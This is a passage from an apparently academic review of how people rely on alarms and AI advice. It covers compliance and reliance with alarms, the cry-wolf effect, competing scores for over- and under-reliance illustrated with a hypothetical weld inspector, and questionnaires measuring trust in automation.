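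Dixon and colleagues found that they do so only in part. The miss group answered true alarms in 0.37 seconds, about as quickly as the group with the perfect aid, so misses had not damaged compliance. The false-alarm group's aid never missed a failure, so its silence was completely safe to rely on. Yet this group's tracking error before any alert averaged 243, compared with no more than 131 in either the unaided group or the perfect-aid group. They seem to have been watching the gauge unnecessarily.

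False alarms also did more harm overall. The false-alarm group detected failures with a d′ of 2.04, compared with 2.61 for the miss group and 3.03 for the unaided students. Tracking error was lower in the miss group (182), but the difference was not statistically significant.

These results come from only about eight people per group and from very poor aids. The false-alarm aid sounded on 72 of 80 trials, so its users could expect to need to judge an alarm within seconds. They may sensibly have looked at the gauge in advance to prepare, which would have raised tracking error even if they trusted the aid's silence. Dixon and colleagues considered this explanation but noted that the students then took longer to decide, although preparation should have made them faster.

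Wiczorek and colleagues avoided some of these problems in their blurred-digit experiment by using aids that made both kinds of error. They compared PPVs of .75 and .95 with NPV held at .90, and NPVs of .75 and .95 with PPV held at .90. Changing NPV had no detectable effect on compliance, but changing PPV affected reliance on the green all-clear. Participants showed no reliance on it when PPV was .75 and clear reliance when PPV was .95, although the all-clear was right 90% of the time in both groups.

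One proposed explanation for such results is that people notice false alarms more easily than misses. That fits this experiment poorly, because every aided trial displayed a cue and ended with feedback. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear misses more than false alarms, so any loss of confidence in the system makes them reluctant to trust an all-clear. Each comparison involved about 30 people, too few to rule out a small effect of NPV on compliance.

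Manzey and colleagues found no obvious spill-over between compliance with alarms and reliance on silence, in either direction. Even when 90% of alarms were false, participants almost never checked when the system was silent. But only the base rate varied, so silence was most often correct in the same conditions where alarms were most often false. A modest effect of false alarms on reliance could therefore have gone unnoticed, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not design the experiments to test for one.

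The evidence suggests that false alarms can weaken reliance on silence, but that misses have little effect on compliance. This is still a good reason to score reliance and compliance separately. If control-room operators keep checking a quiet panel, the problem may be false alarms, and lowering the system's threshold to catch more events could make it worse.

### Three strategies behind one average

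Manzey and colleagues classify people by the share of alerts they answer. Someone who answers 90% or more is a *positive extreme responder*, and someone who answers 10% or fewer is a *negative extreme responder*. Everyone in between has a *mixed* strategy. Probability matching, in which people answer alerts in proportion to the alerts' PPV, is one mixed strategy, unless the PPV is close to 0 or 1.

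Suppose ten operators have alarms with a PPV of .3, and three of them answer every alarm while seven answer none. Their average response rate is 30%, as probability matching predicts, although none of them is matching. An evaluator who saw only the average might give all ten the same training, even though three need to respond less often and the other seven may need a reason to respond.

The first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, in which participants could not check the alarms, had a similar result. At PPVs of .5 and below, the group averages looked like almost perfect matching. But of the 35 people in those conditions, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 had a mixed strategy and 3 answered every alarm. The people with mixed strategies mostly answered more often than matching would predict. They answered 20% of alarms at a PPV of .1, 47% at .3 and 66% at .5. Only the 47% did not differ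 significantly from the PPV, and that group had just five people.

Cut-offs can also hide changes over time. An operator who answers the first 20 of 100 alarms and ignores the other 80 counts as mixed, despite switching from one extreme strategy to the opposite one. Schuler therefore split a 100-trial session into quarters in an experiment with 125 students, who could check a simulated drone's images for threats. Among those whose alarms had a PPV of .18, blind compliance fell from 26% in the first quarter to 6% in the last. With a PPV of .67, it rose from 34% to 54%. A drawback of shorter periods is that they contain fewer alarms. The group with a PPV of .18 saw only about 11 per quarter, and two departures from a strategy were enough to make someone "mixed".

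### The cry-wolf effect

When many alarms turn out to be false, operators may answer later ones slowly or not at all, which researchers call the *cry-wolf effect*. Manzey and colleagues studied it in four experiments with 256 participants. The alarm caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. Participants practised with it and then saw its true error counts. They gained two points for each correct decision about a container, lost two for each wrong one, and earned further points on a simultaneous arithmetic task.

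| Experiment | People | Time to check | Other tasks | Commonest response at PPV .1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | No checking possible | Arithmetic | Ignore |
| 2 | 80 | About 8 seconds | Arithmetic | Check |
| 3 | 60 | About 14 seconds | Arithmetic | Check |
| 4 | 60 | About 8 seconds | Arithmetic and coolant changes | Ignore |

In the first experiment, participants whose alarms had a PPV of .1 answered only about 16% of them by the second block of trials. They could not check the alarms, and misses and needless repairs carried equal penalties, so ignoring those alarms was the best policy. Most of this cry-wolf effect was therefore good judgement, but the same behaviour would have been dangerous in a plant where a miss was far worse than a needless repair.

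Access to the raw data nearly eliminated the effect. In the second experiment nobody ignored more than 90% of alarms, and only two of the 32 people with PPVs of .1 or .3 ignored more than half in the second block. They checked almost everything instead. As a result, people with the least reliable alarms made the most accurate decisions about them. At a PPV of .1, 98% of decisions were correct, compared with 82% at .7 and 87% at .9, where participants more often obeyed without checking. But the checking reduced work on the other task. In the three conditions with PPVs of .5 or below, participants completed about 61 arithmetic orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

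With equal penalties, a check is worth as much at a PPV of .1 as at .9, because the better choice without checking carries a 10% risk of error in both cases. Yet participants accepted that risk far more readily when the possible error was a needless repair than when it was a miss. They may have treated misses as worse, as they would be in a real chemical plant, even though the game penalized both errors equally. Manzey and colleagues also suggest that people generally find it more tolerable to be wrong after following a system than after ignoring it.

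In the third experiment, making each check take almost twice as long reduced checking only slightly. In the fourth, adding the coolant task reduced it much more. Participants ignored most alarms at a PPV of .1, and three of the 12 in that condition ignored more than 90%. At .7, they now obeyed most alarms without checking. At .3 and .5, checking remained the most common response. These results suggest that access to the data protects against the cry-wolf effect only when operators have time to use it.

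The extra work also changed how people treated silence. In the second experiment, a fall in NPV from .98 to .93 raised the share of silences that participants checked from zero to about 40%. In the fourth experiment, the same fall raised it to only about 9%.

All the participants were students, a check always revealed the truth, and acting on an alarm took only a few clicks. Real responses usually take much more work, so Manzey and colleagues warn that the experiments may overstate how readily people obey alarms with a high PPV. An evaluator who tests operators who have no other tasks may likewise see careful checking that would not happen on a busy shift.

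## Scoring over-reliance and under-reliance on AI advice

Unlike an alarm, which signals that something may be wrong, an AI adviser usually proposes an answer. Researchers can therefore compare the AI's answer with the person's in each case and judge whether the person should have adopted it. But they use the same names for scores with different formulas, and the same person can be over-reliant by one score and under-reliant by another.

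### Deciding before or after seeing the advice

In a *sequential* experiment, the person decides alone, sees the AI's advice and then decides again. In a *concurrent* experiment, the person sees the case and the advice together and decides once.

Suppose an AI reports a crack in an X-ray image of a weld, and the inspector viewing the image reports one too. In a concurrent experiment, nobody can tell whether the advice persuaded the inspector or the inspector would have reported the crack anyway. For this reason, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ask people for an initial decision before showing them the advice. They also see an ethical difference between an error that the AI talked someone into and an error that the person would have made alone. Adding a group that works without AI to a concurrent experiment shows how much the advice changes accuracy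 on average, but not which decisions it changed.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that the sequential design doesn't match many real jobs, where people make no independent decision before the AI gives its advice. People who have committed to an answer may also stick to it, so a sequential experiment could understate how readily they would follow the same advice at work.

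Fogliato and colleagues compared the two designs by asking people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. They found no clear difference in accuracy between people who saw the AI's prediction immediately and people who made their own prediction first. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* and found that the best attainable score differed between the two groups, so similar accuracy may not mean that both groups used the advice equally well.

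Most experiments use the sequential design. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed in April 2026, 20 used it and 4 used the concurrent design; some used both.

### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The simplest scores count how often people end up with the AI's answer:

agreement fraction = final decisions that match the advice / all decisions

switch fraction = switches to the AI's answer / initial disagreements

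The agreement fraction works in either design but, like agreement with alarms, it includes cases in which the person would have given the same answer without the advice. The switch fraction excludes those cases, so it requires people to make an initial decision before they see the advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) restricts its measures of appropriate reliance to cases of initial disagreement because initial agreement is not clear evidence of reliance.

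For numerical estimates, researchers use the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

The weight of advice is the change in a person's estimate divided by the difference between the advice and the initial estimate. If a planner expects a repair to take 100 hours, the AI suggests 140 and the planner settles on 110, the weight of advice is 10/40, or .25. A value of 0 means the planner ignored the advice, and 1 means the planner adopted it fully. Many papers use the absolute values of the two differences. A planner who moved away from the advice, to 90 hours, would then also score .25, so it is better to keep the signs. Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down in their appendix, which would turn .25 into 4. The score is undefined when the advice matches the initial estimate.

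None of these scores depends on whether the advice was right. An inspector with a switch fraction of 90% could be sensible or gullible.

### One inspector, 100 welds

Suppose the inspector judges 100 weld images as cracked or sound, first alone and then with the AI's advice. The inspector's first judgment and the AI's advice are both right in 56 cases, only the AI is right in 24, only the inspector in 14, and neither in 6. The inspector alone is therefore 70% accurate and the AI 80%. Because there are only two possible answers, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is right, which happens in 38 cases (24 + 14).

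The inspector switches to the AI's answer in 12 of the 24 cases where only the AI is right, and keeps their own answer in 7 of the 14 cases where only the inspector is right. In the 62 cases where they agree, the inspector keeps the shared answer.

Schemmer and colleagues score such a person with a pair of numbers, *relative AI reliance* (RAIR) and *relative self-reliance* (RSR):

RAIR = switches to right advice / cases where only the AI was right at first = 12/24 = 50%

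RSR = refusals of wrong advice / cases where only the person was right at first = 7/14 = 50%

Joint accuracy is 56 + 12 + 7, or 75%, compared with 70% for the inspector alone. An inspector who tossed a coin at every disagreement would on average be right in 12 of the 24 cases and 7 of the 14, which also gives 75%, so the improvement is not evidence that the inspector can spot the AI's mistakes. It comes entirely from the AI being right more often than the inspector when they disagree. Always following the AI would have given 80%.

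More generally, someone who follows the AI in a random share *q* of disagreements has an expected RAIR of *q* and an expected RSR of 1 − *q*, which always add up to 100%. A sum above 100% is therefore evidence that the person can tell good advice from bad, but a high value of either score alone is not. In signal detection theory, RAIR is a hit rate and 1 − RSR is a false-alarm rate, so evaluators can also use them to calculate d′, which is zero for this inspector.

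*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), a study of advice from large language models, divides the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice. The inspector's ratio is 1, which again indicates that the inspector does not distinguish right advice from wrong. The ratio can mislead when people rarely follow any advice. Someone who accepts 2% of right advice and 1% of wrong advice scores 2, even though they reject 98% of the right advice.

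These scores also need more than 100 cases, because RAIR here depends on only 24 decisions and RSR on only 14. The 95% margins of error are roughly 20 and 26 percentage points, so an inspector with some real skill could easily produce the same counts.

Adding the two scores changes the interpretation of the experiment in which Schemmer and colleagues introduced them. In that experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a classifier. The classifier was 86% accurate in general but was right on only half of the 16 reviews the researchers selected. Some participants also saw which words had most influenced each prediction.

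| Group | RAIR | RSR | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 29.6% | 71.9% | 101.5% |
| Advice with highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% | 108.3% |

Participants without explanations switched to right advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, so they mostly kept their initial answers whatever the AI advised. Schemmer and colleagues took the RSR of 71.9% as a sign that these participants could recognise wrong advice to a high degree, but the similar switching rates suggest otherwise. With highlighted words as explanations, the gap grew to about 8 points, which suggests that the explanations helped a little, though the increase in RAIR was only borderline significant (p = .05).

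### Which cases belong in the denominator

Raees and Papangelis found three competing views of appropriate reliance in their 22 experiments. Ten experiments took the *traditional* view, which is based only on comparing the advice with the final decision. Another ten took the *appropriateness* view of Schemmer and colleagues, which covers only initial disagreements. The other two took the *dominance* view, which is based on whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful. The table gives each view's label for every possible pattern, with the inspector's counts.

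| Person at first | AI | Person at the end | Cases | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 12 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 12 | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
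| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 7 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 7 | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | 56 | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

The dominance labels are confusing, since they describe a person who was wrong and rightly switched as over-reliant. The bigger practical problem is that researchers divide by different totals when they report over-reliance and under-reliance rates. Here are three versions for the same inspector:

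| Method | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by all wrong advice and all right advice | 13/20 = 65% | 12/80 = 15% |
| Divide by cases where only the person, or only the AI, was right at first | 7/14 = 50% | 12/24 = 50% |
| Divide by all initial disagreements, as in the appendix of Raees and Papangelis | 7/38 = 18% | 12/38 = 32% |

The inspector scores as mainly over-reliant in the top row, balanced in the middle row and mainly under-reliant in the bottom row. The top row includes the six cases in which the inspector and the AI independently made the same mistake. Those cases matter for safety because nobody caught the error, but they do not show that the advice misled anyone. The rates in the bottom row depend heavily on how accurate the AI is. If the AI makes fewer mistakes, the over-reliance rate tends to fall even if the person is just as gullible as before. The middle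 row is the best guide to how the person handles advice, but it is safest to publish the counts for all eight patterns so that readers can calculate any of these rates.

Of the 22 experiments, 13 reported over-reliance as a separate measure, but only 8 did so for under-reliance. Twenty used novices, and most of the 22 scored one-off interactions, which cannot show how reliance changes as people get to know a system. Raees and Papangelis counted interventions meant to improve reliance as helpful in seven studies, harmful in five and without clear effect in six. The studies define success differently, so these counts are hard to interpret. The review also excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so measurement in the wider field is probably weaker than in these 22 experiments.

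### Scoring a single decision

Evaluators who have no initial decision can still test whether people follow advice indiscriminately. Let *A* be the share of advice that a person follows and *a* the AI's accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues show that, in a task with two possible answers, someone who cannot tell right advice from wrong has an expected accuracy of

*Aa* + (1 − *A*)(1 − *a*)

The inspector's final answer matched the AI's in 81 cases. Someone who followed a random 81% of the advice from an AI that is 80% accurate would be right about 69% of the time. The inspector was right 75% of the time. By this test, the inspector can tell good advice from bad, although RAIR and RSR showed no such ability.

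Both results are correct. The inspector knows something about welds, and so independently reached the same answer as the AI in 56 of the 80 cases where the AI was right but only 6 of the 20 where it was wrong. This knowledge raises the inspector's concurrent score. RAIR and RSR measure only whether the inspector can work out who is right once a disagreement appears. An evaluator who wants to know whether people can catch an AI's errors after seeing its advice needs the sequential design.

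Schoeffer and colleagues also show that accuracy alone is a poor guide to an intervention's effect, because two interventions can raise it equally while changing reliance in different ways. In their hypothetical example, the AI is 70% accurate and people follow half of its advice at random, which makes them 50% accurate. One change to the display reduces adherence to 30% and another raises it to 90%, and both bring accuracy up to 60%. With the first change, people follow only right advice but still reject much of it. With the second, they reject only right advice and follow all the wrong advice.

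### Splitting the score by stage

For a graduated system, evaluators should calculate RAIR and RSR separately for each stage. Suppose the AI marks some of its answers "caution" and others "high confidence". The inspector's 38 disagreements might divide like this:

| Stage | Switched when only the AI was right | RAIR | Stood firm when only the inspector was right | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | 4 of 12 | 33% | 6 of 10 | 60% |
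| High confidence | 8 of 12 | 67% | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| Both together | 12 of 24 | 50% | 7 of 14 | 50% |

The pooled scores were the same as those of someone tossing a coin, but the inspector responded strongly to the labels, switching in 8 of 22 disagreements under caution (36%) and 11 of 16 under high confidence (69%). The inspector was right to switch more often under high confidence, because the AI was correct in 75% of those disagreements and 55% of the caution ones.

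The labels therefore helped the inspector, but the pooled score doesn't show the benefit. If the inspector had switched at those two rates but picked which cases to switch at random within each stage, they would have been right in about 20 of the 38 disagreements. They were right in 19, because within each stage they followed wrong advice slightly more often than right advice. With so few cases, that difference could easily be chance. The inspector's response to the labels is clearer, though an evaluator would want more than 38 disagreements before relying on it.

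The AI is right in three out of four of the high-confidence disagreements. If the inspector has only the label to go on and both kinds of error are equally bad, the inspector should follow the AI every time. This would raise the number of right answers from 9 to 12, but lower RSR from 25% to zero. A trainer who took the 25% as a sign of serious over-reliance might urge the inspector to challenge confident answers more often, which would be bad advice under these conditions.

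### Separating too much reliance from poor discrimination

Guo and colleagues reject the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which judges each decision by whether the advice turned out to be right. People do not know whether the advice is right when they decide. They argue that the definition mixes up the difficulty of knowing how often the AI is right with the difficulty of recognising the cases in which it is more likely to be right than the person deciding.

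They point out that the definition can also produce contradictory diagnoses. With AI help, the inspector scores 75%, which is better than the inspector alone but worse than the AI alone. This suggests the inspector should follow the AI more. But the traditional rates were 65% for over-reliance and 15% for under-reliance, which suggests following it less. Another objection is that a yes-or-no verdict counts a mistaken choice between two nearly equal options as heavily as an obviously bad choice.

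Guo and colleagues instead compare the person with an imaginary rational decision-maker, who sees the case, the person's initial answer and the AI's answer. This decision-maker knows how likely each answer is to be right given that information, and chooses between them. A person's *reliance level* is the share of initial disagreements in which they choose the AI's answer. They over-rely if this share is higher than the rational decision-maker's and under-rely if it is lower.

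In the inspector example, suppose that 10 of the caution images are visibly smudged and that the AI is right in only 3 of those disagreements. It is right in 21 of the other 28 disagreements. The rational decision-maker sides with the inspector on smudged images and with the AI on the rest.

| Quantity | How to calculate it | Right answers per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | Always follow the AI or always follow the person, whichever is better | 80 |
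| Rational benchmark | Make the best choice in each case | 84 |
| Best score at the person's reliance level | Follow the AI in 19 disagreements, chosen as well as possible | 79.5 |
| Actual score | Count the inspector's right answers | 75 |

The rational decision-maker follows the AI in 28 of the 38 disagreements (74%), and the inspector follows it in 19 (50%), so the inspector under-relies. Someone who can follow the AI in only 19 disagreements has to reject its advice in 9 cases where it has a 75% chance of being right. Each rejection lowers the number of right answers by 0.5 on average, so the *reliance loss* is 4.5. The remaining gap, between 79.5 and 75 right answers, is the *discrimination loss*. It is also 4.5, and it comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the difference between benchmark and baseline, here 4, to compare different tasks.

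The two losses call for different remedies. Telling people how accurate the AI is may correct a mistaken general belief about it. If people fail to use information about individual cases, designers might present that information better, reward careful decisions or make people think before they see the advice.

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a US law-school admission test with help from an AI. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to improve performance because they encouraged over-reliance. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI more than they should have, but that this reduced their performance only slightly. Almost all the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so making people generally more sceptical would have helped little.

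In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than the participants at detecting fake hotel reviews that even a perfectly rational decision-maker would have gained little from considering the participants' answers. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to testing whether people and AI can do better together.

### In defence of scoring by outcomes

Outcome-based scores are easier to calculate because evaluators need only the two decisions, the advice and the right answer. The rational benchmark requires an estimate of how likely the AI was to be right given everything the person could see. When no two cases contain the same information, as with written reviews, a benchmark fitted to the data ends up using the right answers.

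For the inspector, such a benchmark would be 94, since either the inspector or the AI was right at first in all but 6 cases. The best score at the inspector's reliance level would be 89. The reliance loss would then be 5 and the discrimination loss 14, whereas the two were equal when the smudged images were the only extra clue. This benchmark again depends on hindsight. Guo and colleagues recognise this problem and treat the benchmark as an upper bound, with a lower bound obtained by grouping similar cases. They used the upper bound for their main results and report that the grouped version confirmed their conclusions.

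Schemmer and colleagues also anticipate part of the objection. They accept that if the AI's errors follow no detectable pattern, people should rely on either themselves or the AI, whichever is more accurate on average. They therefore regard scores of 100% on both RAIR and RSR as a theoretical goal that people are unlikely to reach. A single decision can turn out well or badly by luck, but luck matters less over many cases. Together, RAIR and RSR distinguish a general tendency to follow the AI from an ability to tell when it is right, but evaluators need something like the rational benchmark to determine how often the person *should* follow it.

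In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) make a different criticism, that Guo and colleagues leave out the rejection of wrong advice. The reliance level does leave it out, because a person could follow the AI exactly as often as they should but in all the wrong cases. However, the framework's discrimination loss measures that failure.

The framework suits graduated systems particularly well. A system with three stages produces many cases at each stage, so evaluators can estimate without overfitting how often the AI is right in disagreements at that stage. Applying the cost rule described earlier to these estimates gives a benchmark for someone who uses only the labels. Anyone who also has useful knowledge of the cases should be able to beat it.

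### Measures from 2026

Campagner and colleagues propose a set of scores that includes two odds ratios. Their *automation bias* score divides the odds that wrong advice misleads the person by the odds that the person rejects it. Their *self-anchoring bias* score divides the odds that the person rejects good advice by the odds that they accept it. The inspector scores 1 on both, with 7 cases against 7 for the first and 12 against 12 for the second.

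Campagner and colleagues interpret values near or below 1 as no significant indication of bias. That seems lenient, because this inspector accepted half of the wrong advice that contradicted a right answer. (They write that the automation bias score is 1 when RSR is 0, but by their formula it is 1 when RSR is 50%.) They argue that an odds ratio calculated from all 100 cases can be less uncertain than a rate based on 14. But the inspector's score still depends on the same 14 cases, so the other 86 add little evidence.

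Another of their scores, *appropriate influence*, uses the cases in which the person and the AI agree, which RAIR and RSR discard. Agreement on a right answer counts in the person's favour if their confidence rises after they see the advice, and agreement on a wrong answer does so if their confidence falls. The score is corrected for chance, so zero means no better than chance. This is a reasonable way to detect influence that does not change a decision, but the results can be odd. Campagner and colleagues applied it to four studies of clinicians. In one of them, the odds of an error halved with AI help, yet appropriate influence was −0.22. This may be because people who are already right and fully confident cannot become more confident, so those cases count against them.

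Their *influence index* is simpler. It measures how much a person's agreement with the AI, corrected for chance, increases after they see the advice. If "cracked" and "sound" are equally common answers, the inspector's corrected agreement rises from .24 to .62, giving an index of .38. Like the switch fraction, the index does not depend on whether the advice was right.

All these scores assume that the person accepts or rejects a single answer, which does not fit work such as building software with an AI assistant over many exchanges. For such work, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, estimate how much of the effort the person handed over. They record the person's screen and keystrokes and divide the work into *n* steps. For each step that involved the AI, a language model then estimates the steps that an average person would have needed without it, which gives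 a longer workflow of *m* steps:

offloading score = (*m* − *n*) / *m*

If a programmer took 8 steps and would have needed 12 alone, the score is 4/12, or .33.

Padmakumar and colleagues tested the offloading score on 40 freelance developers who built small web applications with AI tools of their choice. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research suggests that people rely more on tools when they are short of time, so a valid measure should be higher in the one-hour group. The average offloading score was .451 in the one-hour group and .308 in the four-hour group (p = .018). The share of AI-written code that developers kept was also higher in the one-hour group, at .152 compared with .052, but not significantly so (p = .072). This simpler measure may only have needed a bigger sample, since the share was nearly three times as large in the one-hour group.

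The score also depends on estimates of the steps a person would take to do the work. Human judges rated more than 85% of a sample of these steps as at least plausible, but the estimates describe an average person. An expert who could have done the work in a few steps would therefore get too high a score. Every step counts equally, whether it involves renaming a file or designing a database.

A high offloading score does not by itself mean over-reliance, so Padmakumar and colleagues also asked each developer ten questions about how their finished code worked. Developers who had offloaded more generally understood their code less well, so an evaluator could set a limit on the offloading score above which understanding becomes unacceptably poor. But a few developers with moderate to high scores still understood their code well. They had used the AI to learn about unfamiliar parts of the task,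 and a fixed limit would have wrongly classed some of them as over-reliant.

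## Measuring trust and how it changes with experience

Behavioural scores record whether an operator followed the advice, but not what the operator expects of the system or whether they would choose to keep it on, so researchers ask people about trust. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires.

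### From one question to twenty-five

The quickest way to measure trust is to ask a single question. Muir's 1989 questionnaire for operators of a simulated industrial process includes "Overall how much do you trust the system?", which people answer on a scale from 1 to 10. The question is short enough to repeat after every decision. But researchers can't tell whether a rating of 6 reflects doubts about the system's accuracy, how it works or how it will perform in new situations.

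*Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), a technical report that became a journal article in 2000, introduced the most widely used scale. People rate twelve statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system". Evaluators usually subtract each distrust rating from 8 and then average all twelve numbers.

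Jian and colleagues built their scale from a list of 96 words related to trust, which seven graduate students of linguistics or English helped them compile. Then 120 people rated how closely each word was related to trust or to distrust. Finally, participants compared 30 of the words in pairs, and the researchers sorted these words into clusters of similar meaning. Each statement in the scale represents one cluster. Participants had rated only the words, so the scale was untested when it first appeared, and Jian and colleagues called for experiments to validate it.

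Madsen and Gregor's Human-Computer Trust scale, from 2000, has 25 statements, five for each of five dimensions. These examples come from the collection in *Supplementary Materials for “How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?”*:

| Dimension | Sample statement |
|---|---|
| Perceived reliability | "The system analyzes problems consistently." |
| Perceived technical competence | "The system uses appropriate methods to reach decisions." |
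| Perceived understandability | "It is easy to follow what the system does." |
| Faith | "When I am uncertain about a decision I believe the system rather than myself." |
| Personal attachment | "I like using the system for decision making." |

An evaluator who averages each dimension separately can see, for example, that operators find an aid reliable but hard to understand. However, the faith statement in the table practically describes reliance, so if people who agree with it also follow more advice, that is weak evidence that an attitude causes behaviour. Agreement isn't always a good sign, since an operator who is better than the aid at difficult cases should disagree with the statement. Aalto University's *Human Computer trust*, a summary of the scale, lists no full validation.

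Researchers have not settled how many dimensions trust in AI has. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes two, one emotional and one based on reasoning. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) has four: affective trust, competence trust, perceived risk, and a combined factor for benevolence and integrity. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) retested an eleven-item scale and found a correlation of .966 between benevolence and integrity, so it also treated them as one. For an alarm or a diagnostic aid, questions about competence are probably the most useful, because few users are likely to have an opinion on whether such a device is benevolent.

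### Is distrust the opposite of trust?

Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale because their word ratings were almost perfectly opposed, with correlations of −.95 and −.96. But those correlations only show how people understand words. The more closely people link a word such as "betray" to distrust, the less they link it to trust. The correlations don't rule out that someone could trust a particular system in some respects and distrust it in others.

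Scharowski and colleagues tested the finished scale on 1,485 people. Each person watched two videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot, and the AI behaved well in one and badly in the other. Ratings of trust and distrust correlated at −.70, which is strong but well short of perfect. A statistical model with a single trust factor fitted the data poorly. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted better, although one measure of fit (an RMSEA of .103) still missed the researchers' target of less than .06. The researchers advise averaging the seven trust items and the five distrust items separately and never combining them.

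Suppose a new operator who knows little about a system rates all twelve statements 2, while an experienced operator who trusts it for some jobs and distrusts it for others rates them all 6. The usual scoring gives the new operator 3.7 and the experienced one 4.3, both close to the midpoint of 4. Scoring trust and distrust separately gives the new operator 2 on each and the experienced operator 6 on each. High scores on both are quite plausible for someone who has learned to trust a system's alarms but not its cautions.

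The two factors could still be an artefact of wording, because every distrust item is negative and people may answer negative statements differently. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that trust and distrust correlate differently with emotions. Positive feelings correlated at .41 with trust and only −.17 with distrust, while negative feelings correlated at −.32 with trust and .46 with distrust. This gives some support for two separate factors, but a habit of agreeing with positive words, or with negative ones, could produce much the same pattern.

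*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) also found two factors but concluded that the overall score is fit for use. In its first two studies, each with 270 people, participants read about either a trustworthy or an untrustworthy AI. Overall trust scores differed between the two versions by 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations. The two papers' conclusions are compatible, because a score can differ that much between the versions and still be similar for people who know little about a system and people who have had mixed experiences with it. The overall score is adequate for telling a good system from a bad one, but evaluators of a graded system should keep trust and distrust scores separate.

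The same paper includes a three-item version for repeated use, in which people rate only how confident they are in the AI, how reliable it is and how far they can trust it. It is much quicker than the full scale, but it leaves out distrust, and someone who agrees with every statement out of politeness will get a high score.

In *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?* (2019), Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found that the original Jian scale is also skewed towards positive ratings. An average of 5 out of 7 therefore doesn't by itself show that operators trust a system. Comparing two systems, or the same system at two times, is safer because the bias should affect both scores.

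If trust hardly matters in an experiment, asking better questions won't fix the problem. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, a survey of research methods, concludes that experiments often don't include all the elements of trust, one of which is vulnerability. For example, somebody watching a video of a self-driving car isn't vulnerable, because they have nothing to lose if it crashes.

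### Does trust predict behaviour?

Operators respond more often to reliable alarms. One explanation is that reliability increases their trust, which makes them respond more often, in which case trust *mediates* the effect. Alternatively, operators might simply estimate how often the alarms are true and choose the response with the best expected outcome.

*Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2010) tested these explanations with 56 people in the simulated chemical plant. The design matches the first of the four cry-wolf experiments that Manzey and colleagues published in 2014, so the two papers probably report the same data and should not count as independent evidence. Five groups had alarms with PPVs from .1 to .9, and participants could not check the alarms against other data. After a practice session with 100 containers,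 participants estimated how many of the system's alarms and silences had been right. They also rated their trust by marking a 20-centimetre line.

Perceived reliability correlated at .65 with the share of alarms that people answered. Trust in the alarms correlated at .35 with that share and at .30 with perceived reliability. When Wiczorek and Manzey analysed trust and perceived reliability together, they did not find that trust mediated the link between perceived reliability and responding. Calculated from the published correlations, the path through trust accounts for only about .05 of the total .65. The experiment had only 56 participants and could have missed a modest effect, but trust was clearly not the main reason people responded.

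Trust ratings were highest for the most reliable alarms and lowest at a PPV of .5, but they rose again for alarms that were nearly always false. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that people were rating predictability. Someone who knows that nine alarms in ten are false knows what to expect, and may report this as trust while ignoring nearly all the alarms. An evaluator who used these ratings to predict compliance would wrongly expect people to follow such alarms more often than alarms with a PPV of .5.

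The result may not extend to operators who can look at the underlying data. Wiczorek and Manzey point out that understanding how a system works normally contributes to trust, and their participants had no way to gain that understanding. They cite Lees and Lee, among others, for a close link between trust and response, but also cite a 2009 study by Bustamante that found little evidence of mediation.

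Drnec and colleagues argue that researchers should concentrate on behaviour, because operators sometimes act against the trust they report. Behaviour is also what trust researchers are usually interested in, and they can observe it directly. But Drnec and colleagues point out that by the time an operator has done the wrong thing, it is too late to prevent it, so they propose using physiological signals to study the decision just before the action. This is still a research programme, and a hospital or an airline could not use it now.

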